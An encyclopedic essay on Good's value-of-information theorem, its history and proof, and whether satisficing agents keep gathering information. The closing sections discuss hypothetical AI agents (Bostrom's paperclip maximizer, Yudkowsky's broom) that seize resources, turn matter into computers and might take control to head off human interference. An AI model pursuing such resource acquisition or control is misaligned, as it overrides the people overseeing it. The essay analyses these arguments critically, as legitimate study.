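# Value-of-information theorems and information gathering by satisficing agents

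## Good's theorem and the kinds of satisficer

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected utility of choosing after an observation, minus the expected utility of choosing without it. A result's utility is a number for how good it is by the agent's own standards. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The British statistician I. J. Good published the best-known theorem in the area in 1967. He proved that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free information before it acts. Free information is an observation that takes no money, time or other resources to make or use and does not itself affect how well any plan turns out.

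Many agents do not maximize. A satisficer accepts any option that meets its threshold for being good enough, even if that option is not the best. Bounded agents, whose computation, memory or reliability in updating beliefs is limited, may have little choice but to satisfice. Researchers disagree about what Good's theorem implies for satisficers. Some argue that a satisficer stops looking once it has a good-enough plan. Others reply that doubt about whether the plan is good enough will keep it checking, or that it may sometimes be better off not knowing. Still others regard satisficing as just sensible search by an agent that must use time or other resources to learn.

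### Ayer's puzzle and its history

In 1957 A. J. Ayer published an objection to the logical view of probability, on which a probability is a fixed relation between a claim and a body of evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) retells it. A gambler is thinking of betting on a horse named Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and a different one given that fact together with many others that bear on the race. On the logical view both probabilities are correct, because each is the true degree to which its evidence supports the claim. Any gambler would still rather bet using the probability based on more evidence, and Ayer could not see how the logical view could explain why. And if a probability based on little evidence is as good as one based on a lot, nobody has a reason to find out more before acting.

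Others worried about this before Ayer. Torsell finds the problem in C. D. Broad's work of 1914 and in John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Probability* of 1921. Keynes asked whether, of two equal probabilities, we should prefer to act on the one based on more knowledge, and found the question "highly perplexing".

The answer, too, is older than Good. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930, left a two-page note containing a version of the theorem. The philosopher Brian Skyrms found it in the Ramsey archives in 1986. Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw who had spent the academic year 1929/30 in Cambridge, published her own argument in January 1931. Her example was a playing card lying face down. Knowing only that it came from a full pack, we give it a probability of 3/13 of being a court card. Then we notice a mark on the back, and we know that only a fifth of the marked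 cards are court cards. The example raises the question of why we prefer the probability of 1/5 to that of 3/13.

Hosiasson answered by imagining a long run of bets. She showed that if the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies, a bettor who knows more will actually win at least as much as one who knows less. She then dropped the assumption about frequencies and showed that the better-informed bettor's total expected gains are also at least as large. The American statistician Leonard Savage independently proved the general result in 1954, and Good gave it the form that most people now cite in a three-page note.

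In Good's setting, unlike the one Ayer was attacking, probabilities are one agent's degrees of belief, and the question is what that agent should prefer to do. A critic could object that Good therefore answered a different question, since he showed that collecting new evidence is worthwhile, whereas Ayer had asked why we should use all the evidence we already have. Torsell reports that Good replied by treating the evidence we already have as a kind of record. Consulting the record is itself an observation, and a practically free one, so the same theorem covers it.

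### The theorem and its proof

An agent faces a set of acts and does not know which of several states of the world is the true one. It has a probability P(s) for each state s, and a utility u(a, s) for doing act a in state s. If it chooses straight away, it picks the act with the highest expected utility and can expect

V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s).

Now give the agent a free observation with several possible results. After seeing a result e, it replaces P(s) with P(s | e), the probability of s given e. This is updating by conditionalization. It then picks whichever act is best by the new probabilities. Before looking, it does not know which result it will see, so the worth of looking first is an average over the results:

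V₁ = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s).

The value of information is V₁ − V₀, and Good's theorem is that this number is never below zero.

The proof relies on the agent always being able to ignore what it sees. Let a* be the act it would have chosen without looking. After any result e, a* is still available, so the best act has at least as high an expected utility given e as a* does. This holds for every result, so V₁ is at least the average, over the results, of a*'s expected utility given each one. Summing P(e)P(s | e) over all the results gives P(s), so that average equals a*'s original expected utility, V₀, and V₁ is therefore at least V₀.

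Good's own proof uses a little algebra. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that V₀ and V₁ can be written so that they differ only in the order of two operations. V₀ is the maximum of an average and V₁ is the average of the maxima, and the first can never exceed the second. Ahmed and Salow give an analogy in *Don't Look Now*. Suppose a government wants to maximize total income, and can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that maximizes that state's income. Separate regimes yield at least as much income in every state as any uniform regime, so they yield at least as much in total. The states correspond to the possible results of the observation, and the uniform regime corresponds to an act chosen before observing.

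In *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954), an agent who can make an observation before acting chooses among policies, an idea that matters a good deal for satisficers. A policy specifies what to observe and what to do after each possible observation. One of Savage's examples is a shopper who can buy 0, 1, 2 or 3 pounds of grapes of uncertain quality and may first make an observation (by tasting a few, say) with five possible results. That makes 4⁵, or 1,024, policies. Four of them buy the same quantity whatever the result, so everything the shopper could have done without the observation is still available. With Savage's numbers, the best purchase without the observation is one pound, worth 1 unit of utility. The best policy buys 0, 1, 1, 2 or 3 pounds as the results grow more encouraging and is worth about 1.26, so the observation is worth about 0.26.

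Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) restate Good's theorem in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* as a lemma about any set of choices and any random variable the agent might observe, and prove it in a few lines using the argument from a* above. The paper studies markets in which a buyer sends a language model to read a piece of information before deciding whether to pay for it. They needed the lemma because an earlier paper on such markets had formulated it incorrectly. They call the result "perhaps obvious" and say that the whole theory of the value of information rests on it.

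Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also separate the value of a piece of information before inspection from its value afterwards. Once the agent has seen e, it can use its new probabilities to compare its new favourite act with its old one. By those probabilities, the new favourite is at least as good. So, leaving aside any price, the value before inspection is an average of non-negative numbers.

V₁ exceeds V₀ when there is some chance of a result after which a* is no longer among the best acts. If one act is best, or tied for best, after every possible result, then V₁ equals V₀. Torsell states that the inequality is strict unless the set of best acts is identical after every result, but this can fail when acts tie. Suppose one result leaves two acts tied for best and the other result puts one of them ahead. The two sets of best acts differ, but one act is in both, so the observation is worth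 nothing.

When the value of information is zero, the agent is indifferent between looking and not looking, and even the smallest downside to looking would make it better not to look. The claim that an agent never expects to lose by looking is therefore weaker than the claim that it always expects to gain. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh remark that buyers who can inspect at no cost will want to inspect more and more. Strictly, that holds only as long as the next inspection might change what they do.

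### An example with two plans

Plan A pays 6 for sure. Plan B pays 10 or 0 with equal chance. (Read the payoffs as utilities.) On average B pays 5, so an agent that must choose at once takes A and gets 6. A free and perfect test would reveal which way B will turn out. With two plans and two results there are four policies:

| Policy | If B would pay 10 | If B would pay 0 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
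| Take A whatever the test shows | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Take B whatever the test shows | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Take B after a good result, A after a bad one | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Take A after a good result, B after a bad one | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The best policy is worth 8 and the best choice without the test is worth 6, so the test is worth 2. This value comes entirely from the good result, which occurs half the time and moves the agent from a plan worth 6 to one worth 10, a gain of 4. After a bad result, the agent chooses A, as it would have without the test.

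Imperfect tests are worth less, and some are worth nothing. A diagram that Ramsey drew in his note, and that Savage also used, shows which. For this example, it plots the expected utility of the best available plan against p, the probability that B will pay 10. Below p = 0.6 the best plan is A, so the line is flat at 6. Above 0.6 the best plan is B, so the line rises as 10p, reaching 10 at p = 1. The whole line is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. An observation replaces the starting probability of 0.5 with one of several new values that average out at 0.5. It is worth the average height of the line at the new values minus the height at 0.5.

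A test that is right three times in four moves p to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal chance. At 0.75 the agent takes B and expects 7.5; at 0.25 it keeps to A and gets 6. The average is 6.75, so the test is worth 0.75. A test that is right 55 times in 100 moves p only to 0.55 or 0.45. Both lie on the flat stretch, so the agent takes A either way and the test is worth nothing, even though it carries information about B. Savage proved that, for uncertainty between two possibilities, an observation has no value exactly when every probability it might leave the agent with falls on one straight stretch of the line. He also proved that no observation can add more than the gap between the line and a straight segment joining its two ends. At p = 0.5 the segment is at 8 and the line is at 6, so no test of B can be worth more than 2, which is the value of the perfect test.

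These are expectations, and the agent may still regret having looked. Ahmed and Salow stress that a tip can mislead and that the theorem is only about how looking appears beforehand. With the test that is right three times in four, in one run in eight the result is good, the agent switches to B, and B pays 0. Without the test, the agent would have had 6 in that run.

### What the proof takes for granted

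The proof is valid, so if looking lowers expected utility, one of the proof's assumptions must have failed. One assumption is that the agent maximizes expected utility both before and after looking. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from an experiment and then picks the worst act available. Given plans A and B and the perfect test, this agent would follow the fourth policy in the table, which is worth 3.

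The agent also has to update by conditionalization and be certain beforehand that it will. In another of Skyrms's examples, a prisoner firmly believes that his captor is about to put a worm into his brain that will make him conclude the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, so he has no reason to want the experiment. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that even an agent that is merely unsure how it will update can have good reason to turn down free information.

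Good's theorem holds under a weaker condition than strict conditionalization, which fits cases where an observation makes some proposition certain. A glance in poor light may only make the proposition likelier. Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves that covers such glances, and himself shows more generally that it is enough for the agent to trust its coming change of belief. This means that, on the supposition that it will end up with a given probability for a claim, the agent already gives the claim that probability. Its present probability is then the average of the ones it might come to have, and the theorem follows by the argument from the convex line.

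Information without a fee may still not be free. Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs, and Savage adds distress. He considers a sick man who could live fairly cheerfully with the fear that he may die soon but would be in agony if he knew it. When an observation has a cost, Savage subtracts the expected cost from the observation's value, so the agent in the example should pay at most 2 for the perfect test. He admits that the subtraction is only approximate when the price is in money, because the utility of money is not quite proportional to the amount.

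Good's theorem requires that gathering information not change the states the agent is uncertain about. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it, which uses it up.

The choice of act must also not affect which state is true, or at least the agent must not treat its choice as evidence about the state. Evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news would be that one is going to perform it, violates this condition, and Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem to show that Good's theorem then fails. A psychologist has put a million dollars in a closed box if her test predicted that the subject would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that he would also take the thousand dollars in plain view. Before he chooses, she offers to let him look inside the closed box. A follower of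 evidential decision theory will refuse, because he knows that he would take both whatever he saw, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty.

Ahmed and Salow dispute the usually unstated condition that the possible results do not overlap and the agent can tell which one it got. Their counterexample is a clock face without marks, on which a glance can place the hand only to within one position either side. If the hand points to an odd number, two of the three positions left open are even, and vice versa. An agent that looks first and then bets on odd or even will therefore bet wrong every time. The example depends on the claim that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what their evidence is, which many philosophers reject. Ahmed and Salow argue that a supposed platitude should not depend on that dispute, which they do not claim to settle.

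The theorem has further limits. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, add the technical requirement that the agent's starting probabilities sum to 1 and add up properly over infinitely many possibilities. They also credit Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that information can leave people worse off when others react to their having it, as happens in games. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for agents whose probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers, given the plausible ways such agents might decide.

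### Four kinds of satisficer

Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisfice" into the study of choice in the 1950s and called the threshold the "aspiration level". Later writers have used "satisfice" for agents of quite different designs, which differ mainly in what the threshold applies to. Plans A and B are enough to tell these designs apart.

Simon's own satisficer searches through options one at a time and takes the first that meets the threshold. If the threshold is 5 and A comes first, it takes A without examining B.

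An outcome satisficer applies the threshold to actual outcomes. It assigns utility 1 to every satisfactory outcome and 0 to the rest, and so maximizes the probability of a satisfactory outcome. If a payoff must be at least 8 to be satisfactory, it chooses B, which has a 50% chance of success, over A, which has none.

An expected-utility satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches its threshold. With a threshold of 5, it accepts both A, which has an expected utility of 6, and B, which has an expected utility of 5. It then needs a tie-breaking rule, meaning any way of choosing between plans that meet the threshold.

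A planner under a chance constraint accepts only plans that have at least a stated probability of meeting some condition. It may use another standard, such as cost, to choose among those plans. If the condition is a payoff of at least 5 and the required probability is 90 percent, A passes and B fails because its probability is only 50 percent.

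## The view that a satisficer stops looking once a plan is good enough

### Simon's searcher

Simon, an American social scientist, set out the idea of satisficing in papers published in 1955 and 1956. Economists usually assumed that an agent knows its options, can put a value on every outcome and work out which option is best. In the 1955 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people can or do make such calculations in choices of any complexity.

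Simon's agent sorts outcomes only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, and it takes the first satisfactory option it finds. In one of his examples, a man selling his house counts any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. One objection is that the man would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replied that offers may arrive one after another, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He added that if extra money matters much less to the seller beyond some point, sorting prices into two classes may be a fair approximation to his preferences.

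Simon also described how such an agent gathers information. It may start with little idea of what each option could lead to. It picks a set of satisfactory outcomes, gathers information about how its options relate to them, and looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all in that set. Once it finds one, Simon wrote, it "cannot better" its choice by learning more. It doesn't even have to estimate what more information would cost.

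Simon thought chess players often stop looking once they find a good enough move. From the middle of a game, there are about 10²⁴ ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. Simon tried his procedure on two such positions and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. A player who finds a move that forces checkmate generally plays it without worrying whether another move would too.

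This agrees with Good's theorem. If satisfactory outcomes have utility 1 and all others have utility 0, a plan that is certain to succeed has an expected utility of 1, which no policy can exceed. V₀ and V₁ are therefore both 1, and further information has no value. A maximizer with the same utilities would also have no reason to keep looking. But if the plan might fail, checking it could raise the chance of success, so an agent that maximizes that chance may have reason to keep checking.

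The 1956 paper is about a much simpler organism, which Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in their survey *Satisficing*, describe as having very limited mental powers but still able to keep itself alive by satisficing. Simon later turned the model into a short story, in which a man named Hugo wanders alone through a castle of mostly bare rooms and occasionally finds one with a meal on the table. Hugo has simple tastes, so he can eat what he finds without asking whether another room has a better dinner.

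Some evidence suggests that people search this way. Artinger and colleagues report a 2011 experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin in which participants had to work out the value of each option from a set of positive and negative numbers. Participants could change their preferred option at any time, which let the experimenters follow the search as well as the final choice. They moved from lower-valued to higher-valued options and stopped when they found one above their threshold. But working out the values took effort, so the experiment doesn't show that people would turn down free information.

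### When a satisficer has to look

An expected-utility satisficer can accept an option whose expected utility is at least its threshold, even if success isn't certain. When free information is available, it can judge whole policies, as Savage's grape buyer did, so its options include "test first, then choose" as well as "choose now". *How to think about satisficing* (Tucker 2016) treats waiting in the same way. A homeowner with an offer in hand may be able to wait for others, and waiting may be the best available option, the worst, or somewhere in between.

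Because the agent can always ignore what it sees, free information never removes an acceptable policy. What the agent must do depends on how t compares with V₀, the best expected utility without the information, and V₁, the best with it:

- If t is no higher than V₀, the agent already has a good-enough plan, and it may look or not.
- If t is above V₀ but no higher than V₁, every acceptable policy involves looking, so the agent must look.
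- If t is above V₁, no policy is good enough, with or without the information.

In the example with plans A and B, V₀ is 6 and the perfect test raises the best expected utility to 8. Three thresholds give the three cases:

| Threshold | Policies that meet it (expected utility) | Status of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Take A without testing (6); test and take A regardless (6); test, then take B after a good result and A after a bad one (8) | Optional |
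| 7 | Test, then take B after a good result and A after a bad one (8) | Required |
| 9 | None | Not enough to help |

The agent must look when its threshold is above V₀ and no higher than V₁, so the width of this range is the value of the information. A maximizer behaves like a satisficer whose threshold is always V₁, so it must look whenever the information has any value. With a threshold of 5.5, the satisficer can turn down a test worth 2. Good's theorem still holds for the satisficer, but the satisficer need not choose the policy with the higher expected utility.

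Strictly, then, the rule allows a satisficer to stop but doesn't require it to. Whether it stops depends on its tie-breaking rule.

A satisficer can also stop needing information when a maximizer would still benefit from more. Suppose the agent can run any number of free tests, each right three times in four, with independent errors. The best policy using one test is worth 6.75. Two tests raise this to about 6.94, and three to about 7.22. A satisficer with a threshold of 7 must therefore plan on up to three tests, and any more are optional. A maximizer would still expect to gain a little from a fourth test and from every one after it, because there is always some run of results after which one more test could change its choice.

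An agent's need for information can also change while its threshold stays the same. Suppose the agent with a threshold of 7 and the perfect test discovers plan C, which yields 7 for sure. V₀ rises from 6 to 7, so the agent no longer has to take the test, although the test is still worth something because V₁ is 8.5 with C as the fallback. Now suppose the agent with a threshold of 5.5 learns that A yields only 4. Its best choice without the test is then B, worth 5, while its best policy with the test is worth 7, so it must now take a test it could have ignored before. The need for information is greatest while the agent has no good-enough plan and looking could give it one, and it disappears once the agent has such a plan.

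### Why settle for less?

A critic will ask why an agent that could have 8 for nothing would be content with 6. Tucker sets out the usual objection in two steps. First, whenever one option is better than another, there is some reason to choose it. Second, nobody may pass over an option they have reason to choose unless some competing consideration counts against it. The objection is especially pressing when information is free, because the most natural reasons for not looking, effort and expense, are absent.

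Tucker replies that a reason can justify a choice without requiring it. On his view, if the agent's current option is not good enough, the fact that another is better both justifies and requires switching to it. Once the current option is good enough, the same fact only justifies switching. At a threshold of 5.5, the two extra units would therefore be a good reason to take the test, but declining it would not be a mistake. Tucker is defending agents that know exactly what their options are and how they rank, so ignorance can't excuse his satisficer's choice.

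He argues that critics have mostly assumed, without argument, that a reason that justifies an act must also require it. But he says that nobody has yet given a good positive argument for satisficing in his sense either, and he calls the result a stalemate. That seems right. We can work out what a satisficer is free to do, given its standard, by comparing t with V₀ and V₁, but we can't work out from this whether the standard is reasonable.

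### When knowledge has a price

The case for stopping is easier to make when looking uses time or other resources. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligent agents, including artificial ones, would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals even if their final goals were very different. He expects them to value many kinds of information.

Bostrom then concedes that an agent with reliable experts to consult may have little need to know things itself. An agent may also prefer to have less knowledge if knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, or needs storage and processing. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

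The larva searches rather like Simon's agent, since it settles on a suitable rock and doesn't hold out for the best one. But it can do without part of its brain because it has far fewer decisions to make once it is fixed in place, not because it satisfices. Information then has less to improve, while a brain still uses energy. A maximizer in the same position could have the same reason to give up part of its brain. Bostrom's concession therefore shows that knowledge isn't always worth the resources it takes, for satisficers and maximizers alike, but not that reaching a threshold is enough to make knowledge worthless.

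An expected-utility satisficer may keep gathering information even when doing so lowers its expected utility. Suppose running the perfect test reduces utility by 2.3. Testing and then choosing the better plan is now worth 5.7, less than the 6 the agent would get by taking A immediately. A maximizer would refuse the test, but 5.7 still meets a threshold of 5.5, so the satisficer may run it. The agent can choose any option that meets its threshold, which is also why it can turn down free information. To rule out excessive testing, it needs either a tie-breaking rule that counts the loss from testing or a threshold that already takes losses from searching into account.

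### When nothing is good enough

At a threshold of 9, no policy in the example is acceptable, so the definition of an expected-utility satisficer doesn't determine what the agent will do. If it chooses the best available policy instead, it will take the test, as a maximizer would.

Simon describes two other responses. The agent can lower its threshold, or it can look for options that it hadn't considered. He suggests that more persistent agents rely more on finding new options, so failure leads them to look more. He had noticed something like this when he gave students and friends a business problem in which one choice promised either a very large profit or ruin, with odds they couldn't calculate. They were very reluctant to keep to the choices he had given them and tried to invent safer ones. Simon calls this "crude empiricism".

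Lowering the threshold may have the opposite effect. Artinger and colleagues summarize Simon's basic model in three steps: set a threshold, search until an option meets it, and if none does within a fixed period, change the threshold by a set amount and keep searching. In the A and B example, an agent that starts at 9 and lowers its threshold by 1 reaches 8, where it must take the test. An agent that lowers it by 3 reaches 6 and can take A without testing. The test has the same value for both agents, which differ only in the size of the step.

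Used-car dealers lower their thresholds in much this way. Artinger and Gigerenzer found that virtually all the dealers they studied started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Two nearly identical cars on the same lot can therefore have different prices because one has been there longer. The dealers' thresholds depend on how the search has gone so far, as well as on the car.

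An agent can also end up without a good-enough plan after a search that seemed to succeed. Suppose its threshold is 7. The policy of testing and then choosing is worth 8, so the agent adopts it. Half the time the result is bad, and the agent is left with A, which is worth 6. If it applies its threshold only to the policy as a whole, it takes A as planned and stops. If it applies the threshold again to the remaining plans, none passes, and it must search again or lower its standard. The claim that satisficers stop is therefore safer for agents that judge a policy once, at the outset, than for agents that judge again after every result.

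### Thresholds that rise

Simon's account of changing thresholds is a bigger problem for the view when thresholds rise. Simon proposed, as a "vague principle", that thresholds rise when an agent finds satisfactory options easily and fall when it finds them with difficulty. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he put this in terms of the environment, with thresholds rising where good options are plentiful and falling where they are scarce. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 5.5 keeps facing the choice between A and B and takes A each time. If this success raises its threshold to 7, A no longer suffices and the agent must take the test it had been ignoring.

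In the 1955 paper, Simon introduces these changes for a series of choices, so the agent can still stop looking within each one. But he also suggests measuring how easy the search is by the cost of getting better information. By that measure, search is easiest when information is free, which is the case Good's theorem covers and the case in which we should most expect the threshold to rise and the search to start again. Simon adds that changes in the threshold would tend to leave close to a single satisfactory option, so the agent would have little of the satisficer's freedom left.

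In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) prove that an agent that keeps adjusting its threshold for a good enough payoff can, in the long run, choose only the options with the highest expected payoff. Their agent repeatedly faces the same row of slot machines without knowing how each one's payoffs are distributed, and it judges each machine by its past payoffs. The agent almost always resets its threshold to an average of the old threshold and the best average payoff it has found so far. Occasionally, no matter how long the run lasts, it instead sets the threshold above that best average, so that no machine looks good enough.

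It gets there because it is never permanently satisfied. When it tries a worse machine to gather information, it gives up the better payoff it could have had in that round. An agent with a fixed, modest threshold could settle on the first machine whose average was good enough and never learn about the others.

The result doesn't cover every agent whose threshold rises in this way. *Case-based learning with different similarity functions* applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to agents that also judge an act by how similar acts have turned out, and shows that in general these agents no longer end up with the best acts. Under one class of similarity measures, they eventually choose only acts at the extremes of the available range.

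## The view that doubt about success keeps an agent checking

Simon's searcher can stop because it has found an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have both argued that a capable agent might never find such an option. Even if its plan has almost certainly worked, an agent that cares only about success has a reason to reduce any remaining doubt.

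### The paperclips and the cauldron

In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom imagines an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent uses some spare resources to verify that there are 32 and that they all meet the specifications, and it corrects any mistakes. It can then run more batches of tests, each much less useful than the last. Because the agent maximizes expected utility, it keeps testing, and keeps acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. Bostrom adds the condition that all this must have no relevant downside for the agent.

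In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom raises the number to a million and considers several wordings of the goal. An agent told to make at least a million paperclips keeps making them in case it has somehow made too few. If the goal is exactly a million, extra paperclips would spoil the result, so the agent repeatedly counts and inspects the ones it has. It may also turn more and more matter into computers to search for overlooked ways it could have failed. It can't rule out that it hallucinated the whole production run. Bostrom then tries a goal that seems suited to a satisficer, any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000. The agent is indifferent between the numbers in that range, and the target is easier to hit, but the agent still won't assign exactly zero probability to having missed it.

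Yudkowsky's example comes from the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote, sets the broom's utility at 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. Although the goal concerns one small place and a short time, and the broom's utility can never exceed 1, the broom still has a reason to pour in another bucket. Its cameras or its memory may be faulty, so a cauldron that looks full may not be.

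The argument relies on Cromwell's rule, the principle that nobody should give a probability of exactly 1 or 0 to a claim about the world. If the broom follows this rule, there can be an endless series of policies, each taking more effort than the last and slightly more likely to leave the cauldron full. The broom prefers each policy to the one before it, up to the greatest effort it can make.

Recounting paperclips and pouring extra water raise the chance of success in different ways. A recount is an observation, and it helps only if it might reveal a mistake that the agent can then correct. An extra bucket of water helps even if the broom never looks at the cauldron. Good's theorem is about observations, so it explains the recounting but not the flood. The recounting and the flood both happen because the agent ranks policies only by their probability of success.

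### How much a check can be worth

These agents are outcome satisficers. Because success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, maximizing the probability of success is the same as maximizing expected utility, so Good's theorem applies in full. For Bostrom's agent, 32 paperclips have a utility of 1, but a 99 percent chance of 32 paperclips has an expected utility of only 0.99.

Utilities of 0 and 1 also put a ceiling on what a check can be worth. Suppose the best policy without further information succeeds with probability p, so that V₀ = p. No policy can have an expected utility above 1, so V₁ is at most 1, and therefore

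V₁ − V₀ ≤ 1 − p.

The value of information cannot exceed the probability that the current plan will fail. An agent that is 99 percent sure of success can expect to gain at most 0.01 from everything it might learn. To gain all of that, it would have to detect and repair every failure. Suppose the plan succeeds with probability p, a check detects a failure with probability d, the agent can then repair it with probability r, and false alarms do no harm. The check is then worth (1 − p)dr. If nothing can be repaired, r is 0 and even a perfect check is worthless.

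Suppose an agent's paperclips have a 1 percent chance of being wrong in some way, and each check finds and repairs 90 percent of the remaining failures.

| Check | Chance of failure before the check | Gain from the check | Chance of success after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.999 |
| Second | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 |
| Third | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.99999 |

A check can't be worth more than the chance of failure that remains before it. Each check removes nine tenths of that chance and leaves a tenth for later checks to reduce. If checks are free, the agent never stops, and it can't plan on a best number of checks because one more would always be better. *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia entry on agents that don't try too hard, gives a similar example of an agent that wants at least one car to be pink. The agent ranks a policy with a 0.9999 chance of success above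 one with a 0.999 chance. If a little more energy could always improve the chance slightly, the agent would use up all the energy in the universe.

Now suppose that making each check takes 0.0005 from the agent's utility. The first two checks each gain more than that, but the third would gain less than a fifth of it, so the agent stops after two. Because each check gains a tenth as much as the one before, dividing the loss per check by ten adds only one check. With a loss of one trillionth, the agent would stop after ten. It would keep checking forever only if the loss were zero or shrank as fast as the gains.

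The example assumes that each check catches 90 percent of whatever the earlier ones missed. Repeating the same check may catch much less. Suppose a tenth of the original risk, or 0.001, comes from a fault in the agent's memory that no recount can reveal. No number of recounts can then raise the agent's chance of success above 0.999. Recounting soon becomes almost worthless, while a check that might expose the memory fault is worth up to 0.001. This may be why Bostrom's agent moves on from counting paperclips to building computers.

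### Whether checking costs the agent anything

Real checks take time and energy, but this gives an agent a reason to stop only if its own utility depends on the resources used. An agent that wants only 32 paperclips gives up nothing by checking, because it has nothing else to spend its resources on. In *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant remarked that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimizing. But that bill is a cost to the owner, and the agent doesn't care about it.

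The designers could subtract something from the agent's utility for each unit of effort. That would make it stop checking, but it would still be a maximizer, now trying to keep its measured effort low as well as its chance of success high. *Mild optimization* describes a similar danger in an agent designed to paint one car pink with as little other effect on the world as possible. The agent would push the measured effect as close to zero as it could, which would tend to expose any flaw in the measure. An agent penalized for effort might likewise find kinds of effort that its designers forgot to count.

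Some participants in the 2014 discussion preferred a fixed limit on energy or computing time. This caps the damage if the agent can't get round the limit. But it doesn't make the agent content to stop early, and an agent with no other use for its allowance would spend all of it on checks.

Bostrom also expects resources to become easier to acquire as technology improves. An advanced agent might need to build and launch only one self-replicating space probe, and could then collect resources with very little further effort. The checks that the probe makes possible can't together be worth more than the ceiling of 1 − p. An agent that is already 99.99 percent sure of success should therefore not launch the probe if doing so would lower its utility by more than 0.0001. If launching sacrifices nothing that the agent cares about, even that tiny gain is enough to justify it.

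An agent with several goals may have a reason to stop checking even if its designers didn't give it one, since time spent checking on one goal is time it can't spend on the others. This is one reason people don't check forever. But it only works if the other goals require something other than checking. Suppose an agent wants a designer suit, a handbag and an expensive watch, and already has all three. Any of them might be a fake, so it still has nothing better to do than examine them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that the real preferences of a superintelligent AI would be complicated and almost impossible to predict. If so, some of its goals might conflict with endless checking, but nobody could rely on that.

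Checking can also do damage, since an agent that keeps handling its paperclips may bend one. If each check has a 0.0005 chance of ruining the result, the agent stops after two checks, just as it did when each check carried a penalty of 0.0005. No designer has to add a penalty in this case, because the agent already has a reason to avoid damaging the paperclips. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that observing doesn't affect how well the plan turns out.

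The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, has a more general complaint. He thinks people who fear a machine takeover have projected an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and he points out that being smart isn't the same as wanting something. Bostrom agrees with that last point and holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. His paperclip agent doesn't want power for its own sake and acquires resources only because they let it remove a little more doubt about whether it has succeeded.

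Another participant objected that a sensibly designed mind wouldn't have just one goal. People have many goals, manage them with rules of thumb, and satisfice, so an intelligent machine would do the same. The reply was that human minds are messy because natural selection shaped them, and that a designer could build a machine that works well with one utility function. That seems possible, but it doesn't follow that designers will build such machines. The argument about checking applies to machines that maximize the probability of achieving a narrow goal, and it gives no reason to expect that future machines will be like that.

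### Deadlines

The broom already has a deadline and floods the workshop anyway. The deadline limits how long it can keep pouring, but not how hard it works in the meantime. After 1 p.m., the broom can no longer affect whether the cauldron was full in time, so V₁ equals V₀ and checking is pointless. It then has no reason to carry on, but as Arbital notes, it has no reason to behave well either, and nothing in its goal rules out destroying the world after 1 p.m.

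A goal that rewards only speed protects less against continued checking than a strict deadline does. J. Dmitri Gallow argues that a superintelligent agent whose sole goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible wouldn't stop to gather resources or make itself smarter, because that would delay the milk. A critic has replied that the agent could deliver the milk first and then turn the Earth into computers to confirm the delivery. Good's theorem supports the critic. If the check showed that the agent had delivered the wrong thing, it could still bring the milk, since late milk is better than none. If the order were to deliver the milk within ten minutes, checking would be worthless once that time was up.

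The same critic thinks that a goal with a new deadline every year can also be safe. Suppose an agent must make exactly ten million paperclips a year. Seizing every resource on Earth could reduce the risk of a miscount a little further, but it might also provoke people into resisting or set off a geological disaster, and either could interrupt the next year's production. The critic argues that after thousands of recounts, even these remote dangers would be more likely than a miscount.

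The earlier example supports this argument. After ten checks, the remaining chance of failure is one in a trillion, so a one-in-a-billion risk to next year's paperclips would be more than enough to rule out an eleventh. But the agent also has a reason to protect next year's production from human interference, and it might do that by taking control before anyone objects. The critic has shown why the agent might stop recounting, but not that it would leave people alone.

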